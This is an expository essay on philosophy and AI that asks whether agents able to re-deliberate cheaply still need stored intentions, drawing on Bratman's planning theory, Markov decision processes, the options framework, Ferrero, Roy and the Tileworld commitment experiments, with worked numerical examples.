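# Whether cheap re-deliberation removes the practical case for intentions in AI systems

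## What intentions do for agents who find deliberation costly

In the philosophy of action, an intention is a settled commitment to a course of action that guides later reasoning and is not normally reconsidered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future (meaning to finish an article by the end of the month) from the further intention with which someone acts, and from doing a thing intentionally. The debate over whether agents need intentions is about intention for the future. The most influential account of this kind of intention is the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intentions as elements of plans. A plan in this sense is a stored and usually partial specification of what to do later, which the agent fills in over time.

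Bratman defends intentions on practical grounds. People settle things in advance because deliberation takes time and effort, and because their plans have to fit together. A software agent that can work out its choice again at every step with little computation seems to lose at least the first of these reasons for having intentions. Whether it really does depends on what function the intentions served.

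### A seat on Sunday's flight

Suppose that on Wednesday a traveller decides to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and books a seat. Bratman (1992) works through nearly the same case in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*.

Once she has decided, the traveller no longer wonders whether to leave on Sunday or Monday; she takes Sunday as given and reasons from there. By Thursday her plan includes a flight but no way of getting to the airport, so she has a problem about means that she did not have on Tuesday. She can leave it for a while, because Bratman requires her sub-plans to be at least as extensive as she believes the plan needs by now, and on Thursday it doesn't yet need a cab.

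Her plans also rule out some solutions. An afternoon limousine would get her to the airport, but she has arranged to see an old friend then, so she rules it out without comparing its price with anything. A cab or a bus after the visit would both work, and she chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. This filtering depends on a demand for consistency that applies to intentions but not to desires. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) gives the example of someone who wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, but knows there isn't time for both. There is nothing wrong with wanting both, but *intending* both would be a mistake, because no single plan that she believes she can carry out includes both.

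When the time comes to act, an agent's intention normally controls what she does. If she planned to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, she starts looking for one.

An intention also keeps a decision settled until it is time to act. Bratman counts resistance to reconsideration as part of what defines an intention. That resistance has limits, so if the traveller learns that she can't fly on Sunday, she has to think again. Less important news need not prompt a rethink. A theatregoer who finds at the door that tickets cost more than expected, but can still afford one, may reasonably just buy it, even if a fresh comparison would have favoured the piano concert across town. This claim is what distinguishes Bratman's theory, and not everyone accepts it. Donald Davidson, whose work shaped the field before Bratman's, likened an intention to an interim report on what currently seems best, which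 no longer binds the agent once that view turns out to be wrong.

The traveller's booking is distinct from her intention. A non-refundable ticket changes her circumstances, because staying on would now waste the fare, and even an agent with no intentions would take that into account. The fare is a switching cost because she loses it by changing course, however little effort she spends deciding to. Her intention is whatever influence the earlier decision has on her beyond such facts.

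### Why not cross bridges when we come to them?

Bratman raises this question himself and gives two answers. One is that we are not "frictionless deliberators", his phrase for agents whose deliberation takes no time and uses no resources. For everyone else, deciding takes effort, money and time, the world changes in the meantime, and the moment of action is often a bad time to deliberate. The traveller who decides on Wednesday what to do on Sunday can use Wednesday's free time to think it through.

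His other answer is that intentions help people coordinate. The traveller's husband is going to meet her plane, and can arrange his evening only if she knows which plane it will be. She also has to coordinate her own plans, fitting the friend, the packing and the cab around one departure. Bratman had earlier called the ability to settle on such plans a kind of universal means, useful to people with very different goals. Coordination depends on stability as well as foresight. In Bratman's examples, people go further out of their way for a lunch appointment with someone who doesn't readily cancel, and an author can more easily justify the early sacrifices for a book if she knows she won't treat every distraction as an excuse to drop it.

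The two answers overlap. Much of the work of reconsidering Sunday's flight would be checking what else depends on it, and a traveller who reconsiders for too long misses the friend. If thinking took less time and effort, the coordination answer would therefore be partly weakened too, though this wouldn't help the husband at the airport.

Neither answer gives an intention any authority of its own. On Bratman's view, intentions affect what it is rational to decide, but their force ultimately depends on how much the general habit of planning helps satisfy the agent's rational desires. Philosophers call this a pragmatic rationale, because it justifies forming and keeping intentions by the benefits of doing so. The rationale therefore depends on the facts, and it would give an agent that got none of those benefits no reason to form or keep intentions.

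### A design for a robot that cannot think forever

Almost at once, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the account into the outline of an artificial agent in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. They were concerned that real agents are resource-bounded, because no person or robot can do arbitrarily large computations in a fixed amount of time. While a robot works out the best thing to do, the world may change in ways that spoil the assumptions it started from. Standard decision theory has the agent choose the action with the highest expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and leaves out the time this takes. Bratman and colleagues allowed that this might be a plausible model for an idealised agent without limits, which could perhaps compute at each instant which of the available actions was best.

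Bratman and colleagues describe an agent that can't deliberate afresh about everything, so it stores plans and uses them to limit how much it deliberates. A means-end reasoner proposes ways of filling in existing plans, and an "opportunity analyzer" proposes responses to changes in the agent's surroundings. A filter then checks each option against existing plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation, which weighs them against each other and adds the winner to the agent's plans. Incompatible options normally go no further, unless they meet a condition listed in the filter override. In that case, the agent considers the option and reconsiders its earlier intention. The filter is only useful if it takes less computation than deliberation, and Bratman and colleagues say they included it to reduce computation.

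They illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a faulty screen, planning to replace the picture tube, and takes a new tube along. On finding that the contrast is off, Rosie reconsiders, turns it up and saves the new tube. In a second version, the old tube is repairable. Rosie stops to make a complicated comparison between repair and replacement, and finds that repair is better, but not by enough to justify the effort of comparing. In a third, the old tube is so worn that Rosie makes the comparison and then replaces the tube as planned. In other versions, Rosie ignores a slightly different spare tube that is lying about. This is a mistake if the spare is better and the comparison would have been easy, but it is right if the comparison would have held up more important work, even when the spare is better.

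No setting of the override avoids every error, because a sensitive override wastes thought and an insensitive one misses improvements. If an override fired exactly when reconsidering would lead to a worthwhile change, the deliberation would be redundant, since the agent might as well adopt the new option straight away.

If deliberation took no time or resources, Rosie's needless comparisons would be harmless, and the only remaining error would be failing to make a comparison that would have improved the plan. The best override would then be one that always fires, which amounts to having no filter. The case for the 1988 design depends almost entirely on limits on deliberation and hardly at all on coordination. *Proactive AI* (2026), on chat systems that schedule their own future messages, still cites the design for its central idea that plans spare an agent from deciding everything afresh.

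### What deciding again looks like now

Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI, is a present-day example that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail. The program around the language model sends it a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. Each query is stateless, meaning that the program sends the entire history every time, but reusing computation from earlier rounds keeps the amount of new computation manageable. One of the tools lets the model write or update a plan, which then becomes part of the history. Nothing in the loop as Bolin describes it corresponds to Rosie's filter. If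 the model sticks to its plan, it does so because the plan is part of the text from which it produces the next step.

Deciding again in this way takes few resources, but it still has drawbacks. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) lists among them the tokens (units of text that a model processes) it uses, the delay it adds and the damage that erratic replanning does.

Something similar may happen inside the model on a much smaller scale. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model lists of two to four sub-tasks and looked for an internal representation of the one it was about to start. They could identify the sub-task correctly about 90% of the time three tokens before its code began, and the representation lasted while the model wrote that code. Yet a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, has too few layers to carry such a state through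 a long stretch of text. They propose that the model keeps rereading the task, compares it with the code so far and works out the sub-goal again. Halfway through a sub-task, they could redirect the model to a different one by interfering with what certain parts of the network read from the task description.

Sen Sharma and colleagues take two of their tests for a goal from Bratman: it must exist before the action and persist through it. They don't test for resistance to reconsideration, which Bratman thought essential. So their model shows that an agent can remain consistent throughout a task without storing a decision, as long as whatever it derives the decision from doesn't change.

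In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, a policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. (In everyday English, a policy is more like a standing intention.) An agent that follows a policy needn't remember having decided anything, and it needn't deliberate either, since applying a rule can be much less work than finding a good one. But the situation can include a plan that the agent wrote down an hour ago, and the rule can give that plan as much weight as a person gives an intention. An agent that runs on a policy may therefore still have intentions, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines intention for agents in Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical setting for policies. Its main inspiration is Bratman, though it leaves beliefs and states of mind out of the model.

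### Forming, keeping, reopening

"Does this agent need intentions?" can mean at least three things, and cheap deliberation affects them differently.

On Wednesday, the traveller faces the question of whether to *form* an intention about Sunday or leave the decision until then. Whether to *reopen* the intention is a question about what to think about. If someone mentions on Saturday that there is a concert the following night, she either starts weighing it against the flight or lets the remark pass. People usually make this choice by habit rather than deliberation because, as Bratman points out, anyone who regularly stopped to consider whether to reconsider would get hopelessly tangled up in deliberation. Whether to *keep* the intention is a question about whether she still has it in the end. Rosie reopened the decision about the worn tube and kept it, and a forgetful traveller can lose an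 intention that she never reopened. Ferrero (2012) makes a related division in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, where agents short of deliberative resources have to work out when to deliberate, when to rely on their earlier conclusions and when to reopen them.

Free deliberation would make reopening cost nothing, and would remove one reason for forming intentions early. It would settle much less about keeping them. A traveller who could recompute the merits of Sunday's flight in a millisecond might still find that her husband had left for the airport. (How firmly one should keep an intention is a dispute of its own, in which Bratman counts six positions.)

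Reconsidering means reopening a particular earlier decision and possibly dropping it, whereas re-deliberating means working out what to do from the present situation, whether or not an earlier decision exists. An agent that re-deliberates at every step and stores nothing has no decision to reopen. It may still turn up for the flight, because flying home is as good an idea on Sunday as it was on Wednesday. Ferrero argues that frictionless deliberators in such stable conditions don't need to settle anything in advance.

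Which reasons for intending remain when deciding again takes almost no effort? Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives from a formal model that when replanning takes no effort, only the reliance of others keeps a plan in place. That may be right, but Bratman's two answers cover more than two benefits. Besides saving effort and letting other people rely on the agent, an intention can pick one of two equally good options and stop the agent from wavering between them. It can also reduce the effect of errors when each new estimate of what is best is slightly off, and keep the agent to a plan while its preferences shift. These benefits variously depend on how fast the agent computes, how accurate its estimates are, whether its preferences will change, and who else is relying on it. Faster computing changes only some of these facts, so each benefit needs a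 separate test. Even if none of the benefits remained, it would still be open whether an agent could be engaged in a long activity, such as writing a book, without intending to finish it.

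## Why an agent with free and perfect deliberation needs no stored plan

Suppose the traveller could work out at any moment, instantly and without error, what it would be best to do next. On Wednesday she might see that the reasons favour flying home on Sunday and predict that she will, but she would have no need to decide it. On Sunday she would fly home if that were still best, and do something better if it weren't, whether or not she had made a decision on Wednesday.

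Mathematicians have proved one version of this claim, and philosophers have argued for another. Both versions are about whether the agent needs a stored plan, and neither implies that she would do worse with one, as long as it never stops her from taking the best course.

### Why the present state is enough

The mathematical version concerns Markov decision processes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines such a process by its states, actions, starting distribution, reward for each step, and probabilities of each next state given the present state and action. Those probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its present state. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

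In the broadest sense, a policy may depend on the whole history of states the agent has visited and actions it has taken. Some history-dependent policies behave much like intentions ("I took the left fork at noon, so I keep left"). A *stationary* policy depends only on the current state, so an agent following one needs no memory of its past decisions. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, credits David Blackwell with proving that, when there are finitely many actions, some stationary policy is optimal. No history-dependent policy does better, though some may do equally well.

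The reason is visible in the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the most that the agent can expect from state s onwards. For each action a, the bracket adds the expected immediate reward, r(s, a), to γ times the expected value of the next state, where γ is the discount factor. That expected value is the sum of the values of the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability. The maximum is over actions, and any action that reaches it is a best action in s. Nothing in the bracket depends on what happened before s, so two agents in the same state have the same best actions, even if one has followed its plan and the other has abandoned its own.

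According to the principle of optimality in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954), the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that the first decision led to, whatever that decision was. If they were not, the agent could improve the policy by replacing them with better ones. The agent needs to know only the right decision for its current state, and in Bellman's words, "it is never necessary to know the decisions required at subsequent times".

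In one of his examples, a miner has two gold mines and one delicate machine. Each time the miner uses the machine in a mine, it either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold left there or breaks beyond repair. The best rule is to use the machine in whichever mine has the higher ratio of expected gold from one more use to the chance of breaking the machine. Having worked the first mine yesterday affects today's best choice only because there is less gold left in it, and a resolution to spend the whole week there would not affect that choice at all.

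(Bellman was himself trying to save computation. With ten stages and five choices at each, there are nearly ten million sequences to compare, and a rule that depends on the current state avoids listing them. Even so, finding the rule can be a great deal of work, which the agent in this argument does for nothing.)

The miner's rule also works after a mistake. Grand-Clément distinguishes between a policy that is optimal from one particular starting point and a uniformly optimal policy, which is optimal from every starting point. The first kind may include foolish instructions for states the agent will never reach from that starting point. A perfect deliberator follows a uniformly optimal policy, so even if she reaches a state that no sensible plan would have led to, she still does the best thing available in it.

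This depends on what the state includes. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) considers a manager who controls a stock of goods over many periods. At the start, the manager solves the problem and gets a list of decisions, one for each date. If the world behaves exactly as the model predicts, the list is still optimal whenever the manager solves the problem again. After small disturbances it is no longer optimal, because the stock is not at the level the list assumed. A rule that gives a decision for every date and every level of stock remains optimal throughout.

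Sometimes the stock level alone gives the manager too little information. Suppose the manager must have at least a 95% chance of ending the year with enough stock. The best strategy in January may allow shortages in the unluckiest few years. In October of one of those years, a manager who looks only at the stock and applies the 95% requirement afresh will try to prevent a shortage that the original strategy allowed. Carpentier and colleagues show that, under this type of requirement, a manager whose strategy depends only on the usual state must revise it at every step. They also show that the conflict disappears if the state includes probability distributions as well as stock levels.

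Facts about the past can therefore matter, and when they do, they belong in the state. The state can include a promise or a half-built house alongside the stock level, and even a note that reads "on Wednesday I decided to fly". But if that note is a bare record of the decision, meaning that neither the rewards nor the probabilities depend on it, then two states that differ only in the note have the same value and the same best actions.

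### Leaving a course of action early

In reinforcement learning, an option resembles an intention more closely than a note does. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes an option as a course of behaviour that runs over several steps, with a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a stopping rule. In one of the paper's examples, opening a door, the agent may start when there is a door, reaches for the knob, turns it, and stops when the door is open.

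While an option is running, the agent's next action depends on both the option and the state. A robot arm halfway through picking up a cup may be in the same position as one halfway through putting a cup down, but the two will move differently. The earlier choice of option therefore influences later actions in a way that the Bellman equation left out.

An agent that can compare its alternatives at every step gains no expected return from committing to finish an option it has started. Q(s, o) is the value of continuing option o from state s until it ends, then choosing further options by the agent's usual policy, which need not be optimal. V(s) is the value of dropping o now and choosing afresh by the same policy. Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent that drops its option whenever Q(s, o) is below V(s) never expects a lower return than one that always carries on. It expects a strictly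 higher return if there is any chance of reaching a state where dropping the option is better.

The proof compares two agents that start the same option in the same state. One always finishes the option, while the other leaves it on reaching a state where Q(s, o) is less than V(s). The proof first assumes that the agents differ only during this option and that both then follow the usual policy, finishing every option they start.

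Until they reach such a state, the two agents do the same things and collect the same rewards. From that state on, the agent that leaves can expect V(s), while the agent that carries on can expect only Q(s, o). (If the option happens to end there by its own stopping rule, both get V(s).) On average, then, leaving the first option early is at least as good as finishing it. The same comparison applies to each later option, so in the limit an agent that is always ready to leave does at least as well as one that never leaves.

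Sutton and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that has to cross a two-dimensional space in as few steps as possible. The agent has seven options, each of which heads straight for a different landmark and is available only within a certain distance of it. The best route from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. If the agent compares its options as it goes and turns towards the next landmark as soon as that is better, it cuts the corners and arrives in 474. The shortest possible route, with steps allowed in any direction, takes 425. Switching early therefore saves 126 of the 175 extra steps that the landmark route requires.

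In a second example, the agent has to move a weight from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the weight to rest at 1, and the other takes it to 2 from anywhere beyond 0.5. If the agent finishes the first option, the weight slows almost to a halt at 1 and has to speed up again, so the journey takes more than 200 steps. Switching to the second option while the weight is still moving cuts the journey to 121 steps.

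When deliberation is free and perfect, the agent can choose again at every step, so no option lasts longer than one step. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) accept in *When Waiting is not an Option* that an agent does not need extended courses of action to behave optimally. Sutton and colleagues point out that options may still help the agent find the values it compares. In a grid of four rooms, with options that lead from a room to its doorways, two rounds of calculation gave every square an accurate value. With single moves, accurate values had spread only two squares from the goal. Options therefore reduce the deliberation needed, but an agent whose deliberation is already free and perfect gains nothing from this.

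### Two routes

Suppose a driver can take route B, worth 10, or route C, worth 8. With probability 0.3, she will find B blocked when she is already on it. Waiting for it to clear is then worth 4 and turning round to take C is worth 6, so she gains 2 by reconsidering rather than waiting.

If she keeps to B whatever happens, she expects

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2.

If she decides again at the obstruction, she expects

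0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8.

Both figures are above 8, so she sets out on B in either case. At the obstruction, Q is 4 and V is 6, which meets the theorem's condition for leaving. The two figures differ by 0.6, which is the 2 points she gains by turning round times the 0.3 chance that she will have to.

Being able to decide again can also change the first choice. If the chance of an obstruction were 0.4, a driver who knew she would keep to B could expect only 7.6 from it and should take C. If she were going to decide again later, she could expect 8.4 from B and should take it, even though it is the riskier route.

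Route C is worth 8 at the start but only 6 from the obstruction, because she has to drive back. Free deliberation doesn't prevent this 2-point loss from switching routes. If turning round were worth only 3, the driver who decides again would stay on B and wait, because waiting is worth 4. To an onlooker she would seem to be sticking to her plan, even though she had compared the options again.

### Deciding nothing in advance

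Ferrero reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. He begins with idealised agents and adds the limitations of real ones step by step. His first agents are frictionless deliberators with full information and a stable practical standpoint (the preferences, concerns and principles from which they decide), but their powers of action are limited. For example, they can't write a book in an instant, so they have to write it a page at a time, in a sensible order and when they have the opportunity.

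Suppose an agent who can deliberate without effort or error is writing a book. She can always work out which page to write next. She doesn't need to remember that she intended to write the book, because she can work out all the reasons for writing it whenever she likes. Nor does she need to avoid reconsidering the decision. We are assuming that those reasons don't change, so she will reach the same conclusion each time and keep writing.

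Ferrero rejects the simplest requirement against ignoring earlier intentions, that anyone who has intended to do something should go on intending it. This would make persisting rational even for someone who no longer believed there were adequate grounds for the act. The decision would create its own justification, which philosophers call bootstrapping. Adding the condition that the agent must still see adequate grounds makes the requirement redundant, because those grounds would make it rational for her to intend the act whether or not she had intended it before. If steps she has already taken have strengthened those grounds, she responds to the steps rather than to her earlier intention, as the driver responds to the distance back to C.

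For ordinary agents, Ferrero thinks there is a real requirement to keep intentions, which he labels R2. It has four conditions. The agent

- takes her deliberative resources to be scarce,
- has an intention preserved from an earlier time,
- takes memory to have preserved it correctly, and
- takes it to be still warranted.

When all four hold, she ought to retain the intention, unless she adopts another that she considers equally well supported. The earlier intention matters here because she relies on it as a summary of reasoning she would rather not repeat, instead of looking directly at the reasons for it. To judge whether it is still warranted, she compares her circumstances then and now. If the traveller thought the matter over carefully on Wednesday evening, she has no reason to expect that she would reason better in a noisy queue on Saturday, so she leaves the decision alone.

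A frictionless deliberator never meets the first condition, so R2 requires nothing of her. She doesn't need a summary either, since she can have the full reasoning at any time. Even for ordinary agents, R2 applies only to intentions they still have, so a traveller who has forgotten hers does not violate it. Ferrero places one other requirement on frictionless deliberators, about what they must believe when they undertake a long activity, but it doesn't require them to keep any decision.

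Bratman would not limit the requirement to agents whose capacity to deliberate is scarce. As Ferrero reports it, Bratman's rule is that it is always irrational to abandon an intention while confidently believing, throughout, that one's grounds adequately support it. Even a perfect deliberator seems to face this demand. Ferrero replies that when she has the grounds directly in view and they are decisive, the rule adds nothing, because she already ought to intend what they support. That reply works when one option is clearly best. The two views still disagree about equally good options, where Bratman's rule favours the one the agent chose first and Ferrero's view does not.

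### Deciding everything in advance

Free deliberation also allows an agent to do the opposite and settle everything at the outset. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, argues that for ideal agents game theory already has a concept that serves as a plan. This concept is a strategy, which specifies a move for every point at which the player might have to choose, including points she will never reach if she follows it.

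Roy's example is a couple choosing between a football match and a concert. The woman chooses first, and the man sees her choice before he chooses. Each values going to the match together at 2, the concert together at 1, and going separately at 0. A strategy for the man is "football if she chooses football, concert if she chooses the concert". She can work out that he will follow her, so she chooses football, and neither has anything left to think about during the evening.

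Roy then considers what the features Bratman ascribes to plans could contribute to such agents. Human plans are partial because people can't settle every detail beforehand, but an ideal agent can. It therefore has nothing to fill in later, whereas people arrange their intentions in a hierarchy that leaves room for smaller ones under the large ones. Filtering out incompatible options saves no effort when there will be no further deliberation. Reconsideration has no role either, because the agent allowed from the start for all the information the game could bring. Only consistency and control over action remain, and a strategy provides both, since it has exactly one instruction for each decision point.

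*Thinking before Acting* (Roy, 2008) identifies a precedent for this picture in the work of the statistician Leonard Savage, who imagined an extremely idealised person whose only decision is how to live their whole life.

The driver, too, could have settled everything before leaving home. The strategy "take B, and turn back for C if B is blocked" is worth 8.8, the same as deciding again on the road. So the driver who expected 8.2 lost the other 0.6 because she kept to a plan that didn't cover the case where B was blocked, not because she planned ahead.

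Ferrero's agent decides nothing in advance and Roy's decides everything, yet they can do exactly the same things in a world that Roy's agent has described completely. Neither has any use for a plan in Bratman's sense, which settles some things and leaves others for later. Ferrero's agent would cope better with an event that nobody had listed as a possibility, because it would reason from the new facts as usual, while Roy's would have no instruction for it.

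### Six assumptions

The argument is sound for the agents it describes. Describing them takes six assumptions, and real agents may fail to meet any of them.

- Deliberation is instantaneous and uses no resources. The Bellman equation includes no charge for finding the maximum, and the driver's 8.8 includes none for thinking at the roadside.
- The agent's values are accurate. The interruption theorem compares the true Q(s, o) with the true V(s). The driver knows that waiting is worth 4 and turning round 6; she isn't guessing.
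- One option is strictly best. If two are equally good, the Bellman equation allows either of them, and allows a different one each time the agent looks. Roy's later work gives intentions a role at exactly this point, even for ideal agents.
- The agent's practical standpoint is stable. In a Markov decision process the rewards are the same function of states and actions throughout, so the traveller on Sunday wants what she wanted on Wednesday.
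- The state contains everything relevant. The stock manager with the 95% requirement needed more than the stock level, and an agent whose state leaves out a promise will deliberate perfectly about the wrong problem.
- No other agents react to what this one will do. The probabilities in the Bellman equation depend on the state and the action, and not on what anyone expects the agent to do later. The couple avoid the difficulty because the man sees the woman's choice before he makes his own. If he had to choose without seeing it, his best move would depend on what he expected of her.

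## How the cost of deciding again sets how long a plan is kept

Suppose deliberation takes time or money, while the other five assumptions still hold. An agent may then be better off keeping a decision even when a better option exists, because finding that option would take more time or money than the improvement is worth. How long the agent should keep a plan depends on how the time or money needed to decide again compares with the gain.

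### Three kinds of case

Bratman classifies cases by what would happen if the agent did reconsider. Rosie's repair jobs supply an example of each kind.

- In a *wouldn't-change* case, the agent would think again and keep its intention, as Rosie does with the badly worn tube.
- In a *would-change* case that is *not worth it*, the agent would rightly switch, but switching would gain it less than the reconsidering cost, as with the repairable tube.
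- In a *would-change* case that is *worth it*, the gain exceeds the cost, as when Rosie turns up the contrast.

When deciding again wouldn't change the plan, the plan is stable only because the reasons for it are still good, which Davidson could accept. The intention itself makes a difference only when deciding again would change the plan but isn't worth the effort. A robot that arrived with no plan and found that the tube was repairable would have to compare repair with replacement anyway, and would rightly choose repair. Rosie arrives already planning to replace the tube and can skip the comparison, so it does better to carry on, even though replacement is the slightly worse option.

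### The threshold

An agent can't sort its cases like this in advance, because it finds out which kind it is facing only by reconsidering. It has to rely on estimates. Let p be the chance that reconsidering would lead to a change, g the average gain when it does, and c the cost of reconsidering. The agent should reconsider when

p × g > c.

Suppose the driver on route B meets a queue that forms at the same spot every day, whether or not the road beyond it is blocked. To find out whether the road is blocked, she has to pull over and study the traffic reports. There is a 0.3 chance that the reports will lead her to turn round, which would gain her 2 points, so studying them is worth up to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points.

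If studying the reports takes a full point off her result, she should stay in the queue. Studying them every time would leave her with 8.8 − 1 = 7.8, while keeping to B whatever happens gives her 8.2. But suppose a flashing sign, which she can read without effort, lights up only when the road is blocked. She can then study the reports only on days when the sign is lit, and expect 8.8 − 0.3 × 1 = 8.5. The sign serves the purpose that the filter override was meant to serve for Rosie.

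As c falls towards zero, the cases where reconsidering would improve the plan too little to be worthwhile disappear, because any gain exceeds c. There are still cases where reconsidering wouldn't change the plan, but it does no harm in them. The sign becomes useless, since the driver can expect 8.8 with or without it.

The same trade-off determines how often an agent should review a plan that can go out of date at any moment. Suppose that the plan has a small chance λ of going out of date each minute, and that an outdated plan loses L points a minute until the agent notices. If the agent reviews the plan every T minutes, the reviews cost c/T points a minute. A plan that has gone out of date runs on for T/2 minutes, on average, before the next review, and this adds a loss of λLT/2 points a minute. The total is lowest when

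T = √(2c / λL).

With λ = 0.01, L = 2 and c = 1, the agent should review its plan every 10 minutes. If c, the cost of deciding again, falls to 0.01, the agent should review its plan every minute. The interval becomes only ten times shorter when the cost falls a hundredfold, and the agent should review its plan continuously only if c is zero.

### Six views of stability

Bratman distinguishes six views of how stable an intention should be, and free deliberation would affect them differently.

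| View | What makes an intention stable | If deliberation is free |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interim report | The reasons for the act are still good | No change |
| 2. Interim report plus costs | Reconsidering also has a cost | Same as view 1 |
| 3. Habits that save effort | The agent has habits of reconsideration that save effort in the long run | Same as view 1 |
| 4. Habits that also help coordination | The same habits also make the agent a better partner, to others and to its later self | The coordination benefits remain |
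| 5. Habits without an exception | As in view 4, but the agent follows the habit even when it would obviously do better to drop its intention | The coordination benefits remain |
| 6. Intrinsic stability | Something in the nature of intending | No change |

Views 2 and 3 add only the cost of reconsidering to view 1, so without that cost they are the same as view 1. View 3 differs from view 2 only by applying to people's habits of reconsidering instead of their separate choices, because people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider. View 6 does not depend on the cost of reconsidering, though Bratman suspects that it has the bootstrapping problem.

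View 4 is Bratman's own. Faster thinking doesn't remove the benefits of being a reliable partner, but deliberation that takes no time or effort creates a less obvious difficulty for this view. Bratman makes an exception when it is obvious to the agent that it would do better to drop its intention. The agent should then reconsider, regardless of its habits. Bratman makes this exception because of an objection the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism, the theory that people should follow the rules with the best consequences. Someone who accepts a rule only for its consequences seems to be worshipping it if they follow it even when they see that breaking it this once would be better.

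An agent that can deliberate without time or effort can always check whether it would do better to drop an intention. Once it has checked, the exception applies instead of the habit. So view 4 can give such an agent's intentions any stability only if the agent has a habit of not checking, even when checking would be effortless.

View 5 avoids this difficulty by leaving out the exception. Edward McClennen defends it for cases where an agent benefits now only if it will later carry out a plan that it will then have no other reason to carry out. Bratman rejects view 5 for people, but conjectures that it may suit artificial agents. A designer can choose whichever strategy of reconsideration works best in the long run and build it in, without having to justify it to the machine in each case. The conjecture was plausible for the planning programs of 1992, but it may be less so for a language model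 that can write out the argument for breaking its own rule, because such a model is more like the reflective people whom Smart's objection concerns.

### Bold and cautious agents

In the early 1990s, researchers tested different degrees of commitment in a simulated world called Tileworld. As Cariani describes it in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, an agent moves around a grid with obstacles, tiles and holes, and earns points by pushing tiles into the holes. A better hole may appear while the agent is on its way to another. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, who introduced Tileworld, gave their agent the filter from the 1988 design with a simple override. The agent reconsidered its decision when a new hole was worth a set number of points more than its current target.

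Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested time-based rules for reconsidering plans in a simplified Tileworld. Their cautious agent reconsidered at every tick, their bold agent only when it had finished its current plan, and others after a fixed number of ticks. By Cariani's account, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. This fits the formula for T, in which a larger λ calls for more frequent reviews.

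In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack studied the filter again in a more complicated Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and earned more if its tiles matched the shapes of the holes. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, but the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest or fastest rate. Its advantage first grew and then shrank as the world sped up.

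Pollack explains the peak by two losses that both grow as the world changes faster. When the world changes slowly, the agent has few new options to filter out and plenty of time to think about them. As change speeds up, the agent loses more by thinking, so the filter becomes more useful. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so missing a good one because of the filter matters more.

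The two studies had different results in fast worlds, where Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent did best and Pollack's committed agent stayed slightly ahead. Their worlds and rules differed, so neither result shows how much commitment would suit another task. In both, the drawback of thinking was that it took time the agent could have spent acting, so an agent that thought instantly would have lost nothing by being cautious.

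### Signals that cost almost nothing

Later designers of such agents mostly gave up the filter override or, like Pollack and Ringuette, tied it to one particular task. Cariani wants a rule that works for any task and still takes less effort than deliberation. He rejects the obvious candidate, which is to reopen a decision whenever some alternative is much more desirable overall, because deliberation consists of working out how desirable the alternatives are overall, so the filter would save almost no effort.

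His own proposal uses what he calls known determinants of desirability. These are the separate factors that make an option better or worse, such as a hole's points or its distance, provided that the agent can check them at little or no cost. The agent reopens its decision if, for at least one such factor i,

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ,

where dᵢ measures how good an option is in that respect and τᵢ is a threshold for that factor. Suppose that an agent is heading for a hole worth 3 points, the threshold for points is 2, and a hole worth 7 appears. The difference is 4, so the agent deliberates. It may still decide to carry on, because the new hole could be too far away.

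Cariani accepts that a rule of this kind is bound to make mistakes. For example, an alternative that is slightly better in every respect never crosses any single threshold, so the formula makes the agent ignore it even if the small advantages add up to a large one. Cariani has not yet tested the rule in simulations.

He agrees that a filter would be pointless if deliberation took no effort, but he doubts that it takes so little when the task is open-ended. His examples are choosing when to change the subject of a conversation and finishing a half-written script.

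### Charging an agent for stopping

In Tileworld, the designers decided how committed an agent should be. Harb and colleagues instead had agents learn a set of options, including when each option should end, by playing Atari video games. Whenever an option ended and the agent chose again, Harb and colleagues subtracted an amount η from its reward, with no penalty for continuing an option.

Suppose that an option has the same probability κ of continuing at every step. With discount factor γ, its expected discounted duration is 1/(1 − γκ) steps, so the average cost per step is

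(1 − γκ)η.

An option that always ends after one step has κ = 0 and costs η per step. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, the cost falls to about 0.11η.

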